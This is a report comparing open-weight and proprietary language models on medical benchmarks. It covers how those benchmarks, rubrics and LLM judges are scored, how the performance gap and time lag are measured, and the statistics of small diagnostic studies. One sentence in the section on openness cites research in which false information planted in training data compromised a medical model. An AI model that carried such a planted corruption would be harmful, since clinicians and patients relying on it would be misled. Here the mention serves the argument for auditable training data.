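# Open-weight and proprietary language models in clinical tasks: the performance gap and access to healthcare AI

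## Open-weight models, proprietary models and how medical ability is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Clinicians use such models to draft notes, search for evidence and think through diagnoses, and patients use them to ask what a symptom or laboratory result means. A proprietary (or closed) model stays on its owner's computers, and people reach it only through the owner's app or paid interface. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Clinics that cannot afford a proprietary model, are not allowed to send patient records abroad or have no steady internet connection could, in principle, run an open-weight model themselves. How useful that would be depends on how good open-weight models are at medical work, and estimates of their ability depend a good deal on the test used.

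### What people download, and how they use it

A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that are adjusted little by little during training until the model's predictions fit its training text. To produce an answer, a computer splits the question into tokens (words or parts of words), runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and obtains a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. All the weights normally have to be held in fast memory throughout, so models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and larger models need more memory. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) needed one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for a model of 32 billion parameters.

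There are three ways to use an open-weight model. The first is self-hosting, where the hospital or clinic runs the model on hardware it controls. Patient data need not leave the building, which is one reason Buckley and colleagues kept their model small. The second is to pay a third-party company to run the model on its servers and provide access over the internet. The clinic then needs no GPU, but it sends its text to an outside company, as it would with a proprietary model. Unlike with a proprietary model, it can switch to another company that offers the same weights, if the licence permits, or later run the model in-house. The third is to run a small model on a laptop or phone. Eight billion parameters stored at four bits each (storing them in fewer bits is called quantisation) take up about four gigabytes, and a model of that size can work without a connection, though with some loss of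 ability.

People can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service, either in an app or through a programming interface (API) that other software can call. The service need not be expensive. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT every week, and that free users get a recent model. But the owner decides which model users get, whereas downloaded weights change only if whoever holds them changes them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company replaced the model behind everyday chats in ChatGPT, while its coding product kept older versions of the new models under the same names. Such changes also affect researchers. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source copy of a widely used medical test, reports that when its maintainers tried to repeat published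 results in February 2026, the version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used in the original paper was no longer available.

### Degrees of openness

Open weights are not full openness. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and can train it further on chosen data (fine-tuning), but cannot see what it learned from in the first place. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, compared medical models on whether the general-purpose model underneath is fully open, meaning that its developer also published its training data and code; on whether the medical data, the steps that prepared them and the training code are public; and on the licence. Part of their comparison:

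| Model | Fully open base | Medical data | Data preparation | Training code | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Med-PaLM 2 | no | no | no | no | proprietary |
| MedGemma-27B | no | no | no | no | use allowed, with restrictions |
| MediPhi | no | no | no | no | permissive |
| BioMistral | no | yes | no | no | permissive |
| Aloe Beta | no | yes | no | no | research only |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | no | yes | no | yes | varies by version |
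| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | yes | yes | yes | yes | permissive |

Med-PaLM 2 is a closed Google model, and the other models in the table can be downloaded. The downloadable models differ in what else they make open. Microsoft released MediPhi under a permissive licence but without its training data, while Aloe Beta comes with its medical data but has a licence that rules out ordinary clinical use.

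The argument for publishing training data is that it lets outsiders audit a model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research in which small amounts of false information, planted in the training data, compromised a medical model, and nobody outside the developer can check for this without the data. The developers of the major open-weight base models used in earlier medical work, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, all withheld their pretraining data. Fully open models have so far performed worse. The strongest one in *MeditronFO* averaged 54.56% across five medical benchmarks, against 63.75% for MedGemma-27B. Gemma-3-27B, which is not fully open, reached 58.65% with the same training recipe, so nearly half of the gap seems to come from the base model and the rest from what MedGemma's developers did with Gemma-3-27B.

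### Reasoning models

Both open-weight and proprietary models now include reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Given a patient with chest pain, such a model may list possible causes, check each against the heart tracing and blood results, and discard some. Each step adds tokens, so the answer takes more computation and time. Developers often let users choose how much reasoning the model does, and the August 2026 update gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for this. The setting affects test results. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review written for clinicians, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.6 to 7.3 points higher on a 100-point scale at its extra-high setting than at its low one. A fair comparison of models therefore has to state the setting. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), a project that audits and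 re-runs medical tests, requested the "high" setting for 20 of its 22 models and the extra-high one for the other two, both from the Qwen family.

### Exam questions and published cases

The simplest medical tests are multiple-choice exams. MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the most common, draw on exams that doctors take, and marking them requires no judgement. One problem with these tests is saturation. The InclusionMed team ran the same eight models on eight shortlisted tests and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models had all scored at least 85 out of 100. Another problem is leakage, because the questions circulate in the public data that developers train on. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues searched their training corpus of 600,361 examples for overlap with the tests they planned to use, they removed 4,197 examples, mostly test questions from MedMCQA. They also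 cite CRAFT-MD, a study in which models that did very well on exam-style questions did significantly worse when the same cases were presented as open-ended conversations with a patient.

Published diagnostic cases are harder. A common source is the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, long accounts of puzzling patients that end in an established diagnosis. Researchers remove the diagnosis, the pathology findings and the expert discussion, give the model everything else and compare its conclusion with the published one. In the InclusionMed version, which has 312 cases, an answer counts only if its main diagnosis matches and it adds no diagnosis unsupported by the case. Many studies are less strict and give credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere among the model's ten best guesses, a list doctors call a differential diagnosis.

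Buckley and colleagues tested how lenient top-ten scoring is. They took 50 cases too recent to have been in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-5 and gave the model at most the first 50 tokens of each, about 40 words out of a typical 1,080. The right diagnosis was in its top ten for 42% of the cases, in its top three for 14% and in first place for 12%. A study that reports only top-ten accuracy can therefore make two models look equally good when neither had to give a single diagnosis.

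### Conversations marked against a rubric

Much of what clinicians and patients ask has no single right answer. For these questions, physicians write a list of criteria for each case, a rubric, and attach points to each criterion. Criteria for harmful or misleading content carry negative points. The score of an answer is then

score = (points of all criteria that the answer meets) ÷ (sum of the positive points in the rubric)

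Negative points enter the top of the fraction when an answer earns them, and never the bottom. Take an invented case: a father writes that his six-week-old daughter has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks what he can give her. Fever at that age calls for a doctor the same day, and a physician might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells him to have the baby seen by a doctor today | +10 |
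| Names warning signs that call for an ambulance | +5 |
| Asks whether she is feeding normally | +3 |
| Uses plain words | +2 |
| Suggests ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −7 |

The positive points add up to 20. An answer in plain words that sends him to a doctor and names the warning signs, but also suggests ibuprofen, earns 10 + 5 + 2 − 7 = 10 points and scores 0.50. Without the ibuprofen it would have scored 0.85. An answer that suggests ibuprofen in plain words and does nothing else earns 2 − 7 = −5 points and scores −0.25. In the Inspect Evals version, a single case can score below zero, and only the average over all cases is limited to between 0 and 1. A harmful answer can therefore lower the average more than an empty one.

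The best-known test of this type is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people deliberately probing models for weaknesses, and they involve both laypeople and health professionals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* adds that they span 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The largest is global health (22% of conversations), which covers adapting advice to local resources; emergency referrals make up just under 10%. The criteria assess completeness (39%), accuracy (33%),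 awareness of context (16%), quality of communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). HealthBench also has a "hard" subset of 1,000 conversations and a "consensus" subset of 3,671, built on 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed.

*HealthBench Professional*, from April 2026, covers only clinicians' questions. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) selected its 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates that physicians had written with ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product. Nearly half are consultations about a patient's care, and the others include documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric, in which a criterion can carry from −10 to +10 points. In about a third of the conversations, the physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. Soskin Hicks and colleagues also enriched the set about 3.5-fold with cases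 that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. This keeps the test hard but will tend to favour other companies' models, and OpenMFM notes that it may confound comparisons between companies.

A rubric score measures how well an answer meets a list of criteria, not what percentage of the care is correct. Physicians who answered HealthBench conversations without AI scored 0.13, according to figures that Inspect Evals reproduces from the original paper. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' answers met 10.19 on average. Busy doctors write short, focused replies, which miss many of the points that colleagues could think to include in a rubric. Zheng and colleagues also object to averages, because an answer can collect scattered points and still omit the crucial safety check. Their own measure gives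 no credit until an answer meets ten criteria, roughly the physicians' average, but those ten may still not include the safety check.

### Judges and the length of answers

Physicians cannot mark tens of thousands of criteria for every new model, so another language model, called an LLM judge, does it. The judge receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It repeats this for each criterion, often ten to twenty times for one conversation. Physicians set the standard and the judge decides only whether the answer meets it, but judges can still disagree. Buckley and colleagues had three proprietary models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, mark the same answers to one set of diagnostic cases against the same rubric. Their average marks were 74%, 59% and 57%, while physicians had given 74%. The researchers found no systematic tendency for a judge to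 favour answers from its own model. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight judge on between 2 and 46 physician-marked cases per task. On three of five tasks, its agreement with physicians then matched the agreement among physicians.

A HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 in the original HealthBench paper, but about 0.50 when the Inspect Evals maintainers ran 250 of the conversations with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as judge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used the open-weight Gemma-4-31B as judge, so their HealthBench scores can be compared with one another, but less reliably with OpenAI's.

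Answer length also complicates scoring. Because 39% of the criteria are about completeness, a longer answer has more chances to meet one, even if readers would prefer a shorter answer. OpenAI estimated the size of this effect by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness, and now adjusts scores for it. The adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. For each additional 500 characters, it subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional (on a scale of 0 to 100), and it adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, averaged 2,894 characters on HealthBench Professional, so its score fell from 56.6 to 54.0.

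Adjusting scores for response length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' version of Gemma-3-27B led MedGemma-27B by 1.4 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 2.2 points afterwards. The researchers deducted 1.47 points per 500 characters, about half of what OpenAI deducts on that test.

The InclusionMed team excluded HealthBench from its index because its eight trial models scored too similarly. The models included open-weight and proprietary ones, large and small, yet the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. This small spread could mean either that the models are about equally good at HealthBench's conversations or that the test no longer distinguishes between them. The team kept HealthBench Professional, which passed the same check.

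### Tasks on clinical records

These tests only require a model to write. In *PhysicianBench*, by contrast, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) had models work in an electronic health record. They adapted 100 tasks from real consultations in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a question. They then loaded the patients' records, de-identified and slightly altered, into a server that uses the same data standard as commercial hospital systems. The model has to find the relevant results itself, reason about them, place orders or prescriptions and write the note. An average task takes 27 calls to the record system.

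The tasks have 670 checkpoints in all, marked by three kinds of grader. For an order, a script checks the record for the right drug at the right dose. For a calculation, such as a stroke-risk score, a program works out the true value from the record and a language model extracts the value given in the answer. For clinical reasoning and documentation, an LLM judge applies a rubric. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, which makes the test much less forgiving than an average of rubric points. Tasks average between six and seven checkpoints, so a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would complete only about half of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, but 28% when Liu and colleagues required three successes in three attempts.

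The patient records in PhysicianBench come from a single American health system, Stanford's, and this narrowness is typical of medical benchmarks. The five tests in the InclusionMed index contain 1,034 tasks, 93% of them in English. Of the 338 tasks whose country could be identified, 318 were set in the United States.

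## What it means for the gap to close

Researchers describe the distance between open-weight and proprietary models as a score gap, a time lag, a ratio of error rates or an average win rate. The same scores on the same day can make open models look nearly caught up by one measure and far behind by another.

### Four measures of distance

Write C(t) for the highest score on a test among the proprietary models available on date t, and O(t) for the highest among the open-weight models. Then

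score gap on date t = C(t) − O(t)

Each test has its own scoring scale, so a five-point gap on a multiple-choice exam may reflect a much larger or smaller difference in ability than a five-point gap on HealthBench.

The time lag starts from a score instead of a date. If a proprietary model first reached score s on date T_C(s), and an open-weight model first reached it on date T_O(s), then

time lag at score s = T_O(s) − T_C(s)

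Until an open-weight model reaches s, we know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since T_C(s).

Open-weight models can lag proprietary ones by only a few months and still score much lower. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag on a general-ability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, which the proprietary GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the gap was 9 points. The gap roughly equals the lag multiplied by the speed at which proprietary models improve, so if that speed doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles.

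The third measure compares mistakes:

error ratio = open-weight model's error rate ÷ proprietary model's error rate

If two models answer 96% and 98% of questions correctly, the score gap is 2 points and the error ratio is 2, because one model makes twice as many mistakes as the other. At 50% and 52% the gap is again 2 points, but the ratio is only 1.04. In both cases the weaker model gives two more wrong answers per hundred questions, which is what a clinic would notice. The ratio is more informative about rare, serious errors, where closing a gap of a few points can remove most of them. For example, OpenAI compared two of its proprietary models on conversations about possible emergencies and measured an error rate of 0.4% for GPT-5 and 3.4% for the older o3. The gap is 3 points, but the ratio is more than 8. The ratio is undefined when the better model makes no errors, as when OpenAI measured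 error rates of 0.0% for GPT-5 and 6.2% for o3 on adapting advice to local conditions.

On a rubric-graded test, 100 minus the score is not strictly an error rate, since an answer also loses points by leaving things out.

An average win rate combines several tests. For each test i, take the share w_i of rival models that the open-weight model beats. With N tests,

average win rate = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N) ÷ N

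This avoids adding points from different scales, but it ignores margins, so a one-point loss counts the same as a sixteen-point loss. The result also depends on which models are in the comparison, and adding a few weak proprietary ones will raise it.

### A worked example from August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their HealthBench results at the high reasoning setting beside those of the company's proprietary models. GPT-5 followed on 7 August, and its documentation uses the same tests. Together the figures are:

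| Model | Access | Date | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | August 2024 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | proprietary | December 2024 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | proprietary | January 2025 | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| o4-mini | proprietary | 16 April 2025 | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o3 | proprietary | 16 April 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open-weight | 5 August 2025 | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
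| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 5 August 2025 | 57.6 | 30.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5 main | proprietary | 7 August 2025 | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | proprietary | 7 August 2025 | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5 thinking | proprietary | 7 August 2025 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

When gpt-oss-120b was released on 5 August 2025, it trailed o3 by 2.2 points on HealthBench and 1.6 on HealthBench Hard. The gap can also be measured as the time since a proprietary model first scored at least 57.6 on HealthBench, which was gpt-oss-120b's score. Among models with published results, that model was o3, released 111 days earlier on 16 April. The best rivals The Decoder listed in May 2025 were Grok 3 at 54 and Gemini 2.5 at 52. gpt-oss-120b did not reach o3's own score of 59.8, so the time lag at that level was still growing.

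Two days later, on 7 August, GPT-5 scored 67.2 on HealthBench. The gap became 67.2 − 57.6 = 9.6 points, more than four times as large as before, and the gap on HealthBench Hard grew tenfold to 16.2. The lag at 57.6 was still 111 days, because o3 was still the first model to have passed that score, so anyone tracking only the lag would have missed the change. A separate lag, for open-weight models to reach 67.2, began that day.

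The difference between the models looks milder when measured by the share of points they missed than by the score gap. gpt-oss-120b missed 42.4% of points and o3 missed 40.2%, a ratio of 1.05. Against GPT-5, the ratio rose to 1.29.

The win rate is the most flattering measure. Against the five proprietary models available on 5 August, gpt-oss-120b won four of five comparisons on HealthBench, four of five on HealthBench Hard and one of five on HealthBench Consensus, which averages to 60%. It had nonetheless lost to o3 on all three tests. Once the three GPT-5 models join the pool, its win rate falls to 46%. (The three tests are not separate evidence either, since two of them are subsets of HealthBench.)

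Reasoning settings and answer length, which have little to do with which model is better, can also change scores by as much as the 2.2-point gap or more. gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 at its low reasoning setting and 55.9 at medium, so a hospital that turned the setting down to save computing time would lose up to 4.6 points, about twice the gap with o3. At the rate OpenAI now uses to adjust HealthBench scores for length, 2.2 points correspond to roughly 370 characters, or two or three sentences.

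### Tests near their ceiling

On HealthBench Consensus, the last column of the table, the five older proprietary models all scored between 88.7 and 92.8, a range of about 4 points, while their scores on the full HealthBench spanned nearly 28 points. More reasoning did not help gpt-oss-120b on Consensus, where it scored 90.6 at the low setting and 89.9 at the high one. Models with similar Consensus scores still differed in important ways. o1 and o3 were 1.3 points apart overall, but on the part of Consensus that deals with possible emergencies, o1's error rate was 18.5% and o3's was 3.4%.

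Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple formula that shows why this happens. They predict a model's score on a test as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the score responds to the difference, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. One unit of capability is about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their scale. With α = 1, a model that gains one unit moves from 50% to 73% if the test is at its level, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% if it began four units above the test.

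A score gap on any fixed test will therefore shrink eventually, even if open-weight models never gain on proprietary ones in ability. The leading models approach the maximum score while the others keep improving, so a narrowing gap on a medical exam where the top models all score above 85% is weak evidence that the models are converging. Scores also flatten at the bottom of the curve, where a test is too hard for every model. GPT-4o's average on HealthBench Hard, reported as 0.0, may be negative if OpenAI cut scores off at zero, as the Inspect Evals version of the benchmark does.

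### "No significant difference"

A nonsignificant difference between an open-weight and a proprietary model does not show that they are equally good. In a hypothetical study of 100 cases, the proprietary model finds 75 diagnoses and the open-weight model finds 65. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with the open-weight model missing 23 more diagnoses in every hundred.

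To show that two models are equivalent, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, say five points, and the whole confidence interval for the difference must then lie within that margin. At accuracies around 70%, this takes about 650 cases per model, even if the two models score exactly alike. Both calculations treat the two sets of answers as independent; when the models answer the same cases, the interval is usually narrower. Small studies are the most likely to find "no significant difference", even when the models differ.

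### Which models enter the comparison

A new open-weight model can look very good beside an old proprietary one. On HealthBench, gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-4o by 25.6 points, but this is weak evidence about how open and proprietary models compare, because GPT-4o was a year older and did not write out its reasoning before answering. Academic papers also tend to test outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that test language models on applied tasks, 6,108 of them in medicine. It measured how far each paper's best model trailed the best one available when the tests were run, using an index of general ability on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 142. The median lag was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

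That figure depends on assumed dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text gave a test date. Among the 746 scorable papers that did, the median distance was 3.52 points. Still, a comparison between open and closed models without a test date is hard to use, because it understates the gap if the proprietary model was outdated and overstates it if the open-weight model was.

The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares the best models or the average ones. On 5 August 2025 the best open-weight model trailed the best proprietary one by 2.2 points on HealthBench. But the two gpt-oss models averaged about 50, higher than the 44.3 average of OpenAI's five proprietary models. Both comparisons are valid, but the first shows what the technology can do, while the second depends heavily on which models are included. In medicine that choice has been narrow. A review of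 4,609 medical papers, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 65.7% of the models tested came from OpenAI. A clinic may need a third comparison, between the open-weight model its hardware can run and the proprietary service it can afford. If those were gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 main, the proprietary model would lead by 11.8 points.

Published comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. GPT-5 must already have existed on 5 August, when the gap between released models was 2.2 points. Such omissions make the gap look too small in a study of how quickly open developers catch up with the leading laboratories. They matter much less to a clinic, which cannot use an unreleased model.

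### How Epoch AI estimates a lag

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The index is based on the formula of Ho and colleagues, several of whom work at Epoch AI. No single test has covered all models from 2023 to the present, so Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests and estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale, provided that other models link their tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 tests, and a model needs results on at least four to receive a score.

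Epoch AI calculates the lag by plotting the best proprietary ECI and the best open-weight ECI over time. In October 2025 it measured the horizontal distance between the two lines, from January 2023 onwards, at every ECI level that both had reached. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI's headline rounds to three. The vertical distance, or score gap, averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was level with the best proprietary model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

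In May 2026 Epoch AI changed how it measures the lag between open-weight and proprietary models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading proprietary model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the lag for that day, and it averaged four months. The score gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

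The estimated lag depends a good deal on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months instead of four. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. Under the 5% rule, it can count as matching newer models than its score alone would allow. Noisier data also shorten the lag under this rule, because a weaker model then comes out ahead more often by chance. The October and May estimates cover different periods and use different procedures, so the change from three months to four is not good evidence that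 open models are falling behind.

Other analyses, using different tests, find longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis from the makers of WeirdML, a machine-learning test, covers 17 tests and sets thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. It measures the lag as the time between a proprietary model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, and each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Part of the difference may also arise because people who run private tests often use outside companies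 to host open-weight models, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

### Why the general lag does not carry over to medicine

None of the 38 tests listed by Ho and colleagues is a medical test, although MMLU, a broad exam, includes some medical questions. Most of the others cover mathematics, coding, science, common sense and computer use. Ability in one field only partly predicts ability in another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, where 1 would mean the tests rank models identically.

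Lags measured within a single field have usually differed from the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis now publishes a healthcare index that weights capabilities by how often each appears in real healthcare work. A lag measured on this index would be more relevant to clinics than one measured on ECI.

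A model's standing on general capability can differ widely from its standing on medical tasks, as it does for gpt-oss-120b. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b has an ECI of 140.8, slightly below o3-mini (141.6) and well below o4-mini (146.9) and o3 (147.3). On HealthBench it beat o3-mini by 19.8 points and o4-mini by 7.5, and nearly matched o3. Judged by ECI alone, it was about level with o3-mini, a model from January 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. On HealthBench the lag was under four months. Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b is uncertain, with an interval from 135 to 148, but the model trails o4-mini by a wide margin on ECI and leads it by a wide margin on HealthBench.

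This result does not show that open models in general are closer to proprietary ones in medicine. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and HealthBench, and other companies' open-weight models may do less well on it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to struggle to keep up in healthcare and other specialised work, because such tasks often involve existing software and specialised tools, and training data for them are harder to get than public computer code, which is plentiful. He notes that there is very little evidence so far.

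## Studies in which open models matched closed ones on diagnosis

In 2025, three peer-reviewed papers did much to spread the view that open-weight models had caught up with proprietary ones on diagnosis. One, in *JAMA Health Forum*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and two, in *Nature Medicine*, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have since overtaken every model in these papers, but people still cite them as evidence of general parity. That claim depends on how many cases the researchers used and which proprietary models they chose.

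### Llama 3.1 against GPT-4

*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 test of the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Massachusetts General Hospital cases. A 2023 study had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 of these cases, so the researchers ran only Llama and compared its results with GPT-4's earlier ones. They added 22 cases from January to July 2024, which Llama could not have seen because its training text ended in December 2023.

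Llama had no internet access and wrote a list of possible diagnoses for each case. Two physicians scored each list independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. A list scored 5 if it contained the actual diagnosis, 4 if it contained something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing came close.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 |
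| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis in the list, 70 older cases | 49 (70%) | 45 (64%) |
| Right diagnosis in first place, 70 older cases | 29 (41%) | 26 (37%) |
| Right diagnosis in the list, 22 newer cases | 16 (73%) | not run |
| Right diagnosis in first place, 22 newer cases | 10 (45%) | not run |

The study compared the two models directly on only 70 cases, because GPT-4 was not tested on the 22 newer ones. Gaige's Harvard Medical School news article, *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, describes the comparison as covering all 92.

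The scoring is generous to both models. In one case the patient had neurosyphilis, and GPT-4 got a 5 even though it put syphilis tenth in a list of twelve, behind several rare inflammatory diseases. Llama left syphilis out and got a 2. In another case Llama's first choice was the right answer, Langerhans cell histiocytosis (a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in organs), which GPT-4 missed completely.

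The physicians also scored the two models in separate rounds, GPT-4 in the earlier study and Llama in the later one. They initially agreed on 66% of GPT-4's scores (κ = 0.39) and 78% of Llama's (κ = 0.69), where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the disagreements may have been about the lower scores, which do not affect whether a diagnosis counts as found. But the models differed by only four cases, and a slightly stricter or looser reading of "the actual diagnosis" in one round could have produced that difference.

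### What 70 cases can show

Llama's lead over GPT-4 was 4 cases out of 70, or 5.7 percentage points. If the two models had answered different sets of cases, the 95% margin around that lead would be

unpaired margin = 1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of cases for each model. With 0.70, 0.643 and 70, it comes to about 15.5 points, so the true difference could lie anywhere from 10 points in GPT-4's favour to 21 in Llama's. Even if GPT-4 had answered all 92 cases, the margin would have been about 14 points.

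But both models answered the same 70 cases, and this makes the comparison more precise. Some cases are easy and both models solve them; others defeat both. Neither kind helps to decide which model is better. The evidence lies in the cases on which they disagree. Let b be the number that only Llama solved and c the number that only GPT-4 solved. Then

paired margin = 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n ) ÷ n

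Llama got four more cases right than the other model. Buckley and colleagues used the McNemar test, which considers only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. The result was P = .35, meaning that two equally good models would differ by this much or more about a third of the time. That P value implies roughly 10 to 18 such disagreements, depending on which version of the test one assumes, compared with about 31 if the models' successes were unrelated. The interval for Llama's lead runs from about −3 to +14 points with 10 disagreements and from about −6 to +18 points with 18.

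"On par" here means that Llama was probably no more than about six points worse than GPT-4 on these cases, and may well have been better. That is enough evidence for a hospital that would accept a loss of ten points, but not quite enough for one that would accept only five. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect differences.

If the true rates are 70% and 64%, researchers would need about 960 separate cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If they tested both models on the same cases, and the models disagreed as often as above, they would need roughly 310 to 560 cases.

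The small supply of cases limits the size of these tests. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, collected every case in the series that came with a diagnostic discussion from January 2015 to February 2025 and got 377, or about 37 a year. At that rate, a set of 310 cases would span more than eight years and a set of 560 would span fifteen. Most of those cases would predate the training cutoff of any current model. A large test therefore has to include old cases that the models may have seen, because a test limited to unseen cases would have only a few dozen.

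### DeepSeek against GPT-4o and o1

DeepSeek released two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Sandmann, Hegselmann and Varghese (2025), in *Benchmark evaluation of DeepSeek large language models in clinical decision-making*, compared both with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 125 patient cases covering common and rare diseases. They concluded that the DeepSeek models did as well as the proprietary ones and in some cases better.

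This was a clear change from an earlier study by the same group, *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2*, in which open-weight models were slightly behind. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 110 cases but Llama 2 on only 18, the nine where GPT-4 had done best and the nine where it had done worst. On the nine best, GPT-4's median score was 14.5, against 12.25 for the small Llama 2 and 11.75 for the large one. On the nine worst, GPT-4's median was 11.0, against 10.25 for the small Llama 2 and 8.5 for the large one.

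Sandmann and colleagues describe their 125 cases as giving sufficient statistical power, but power depends on the size of the difference being tested. If answers were marked only right or wrong and about 70% were right, an unpaired comparison of two models on 125 cases would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Using graded scores and testing the models on the same cases both narrow that margin, so the study could probably have detected a large gap between the models but might have missed a small one.

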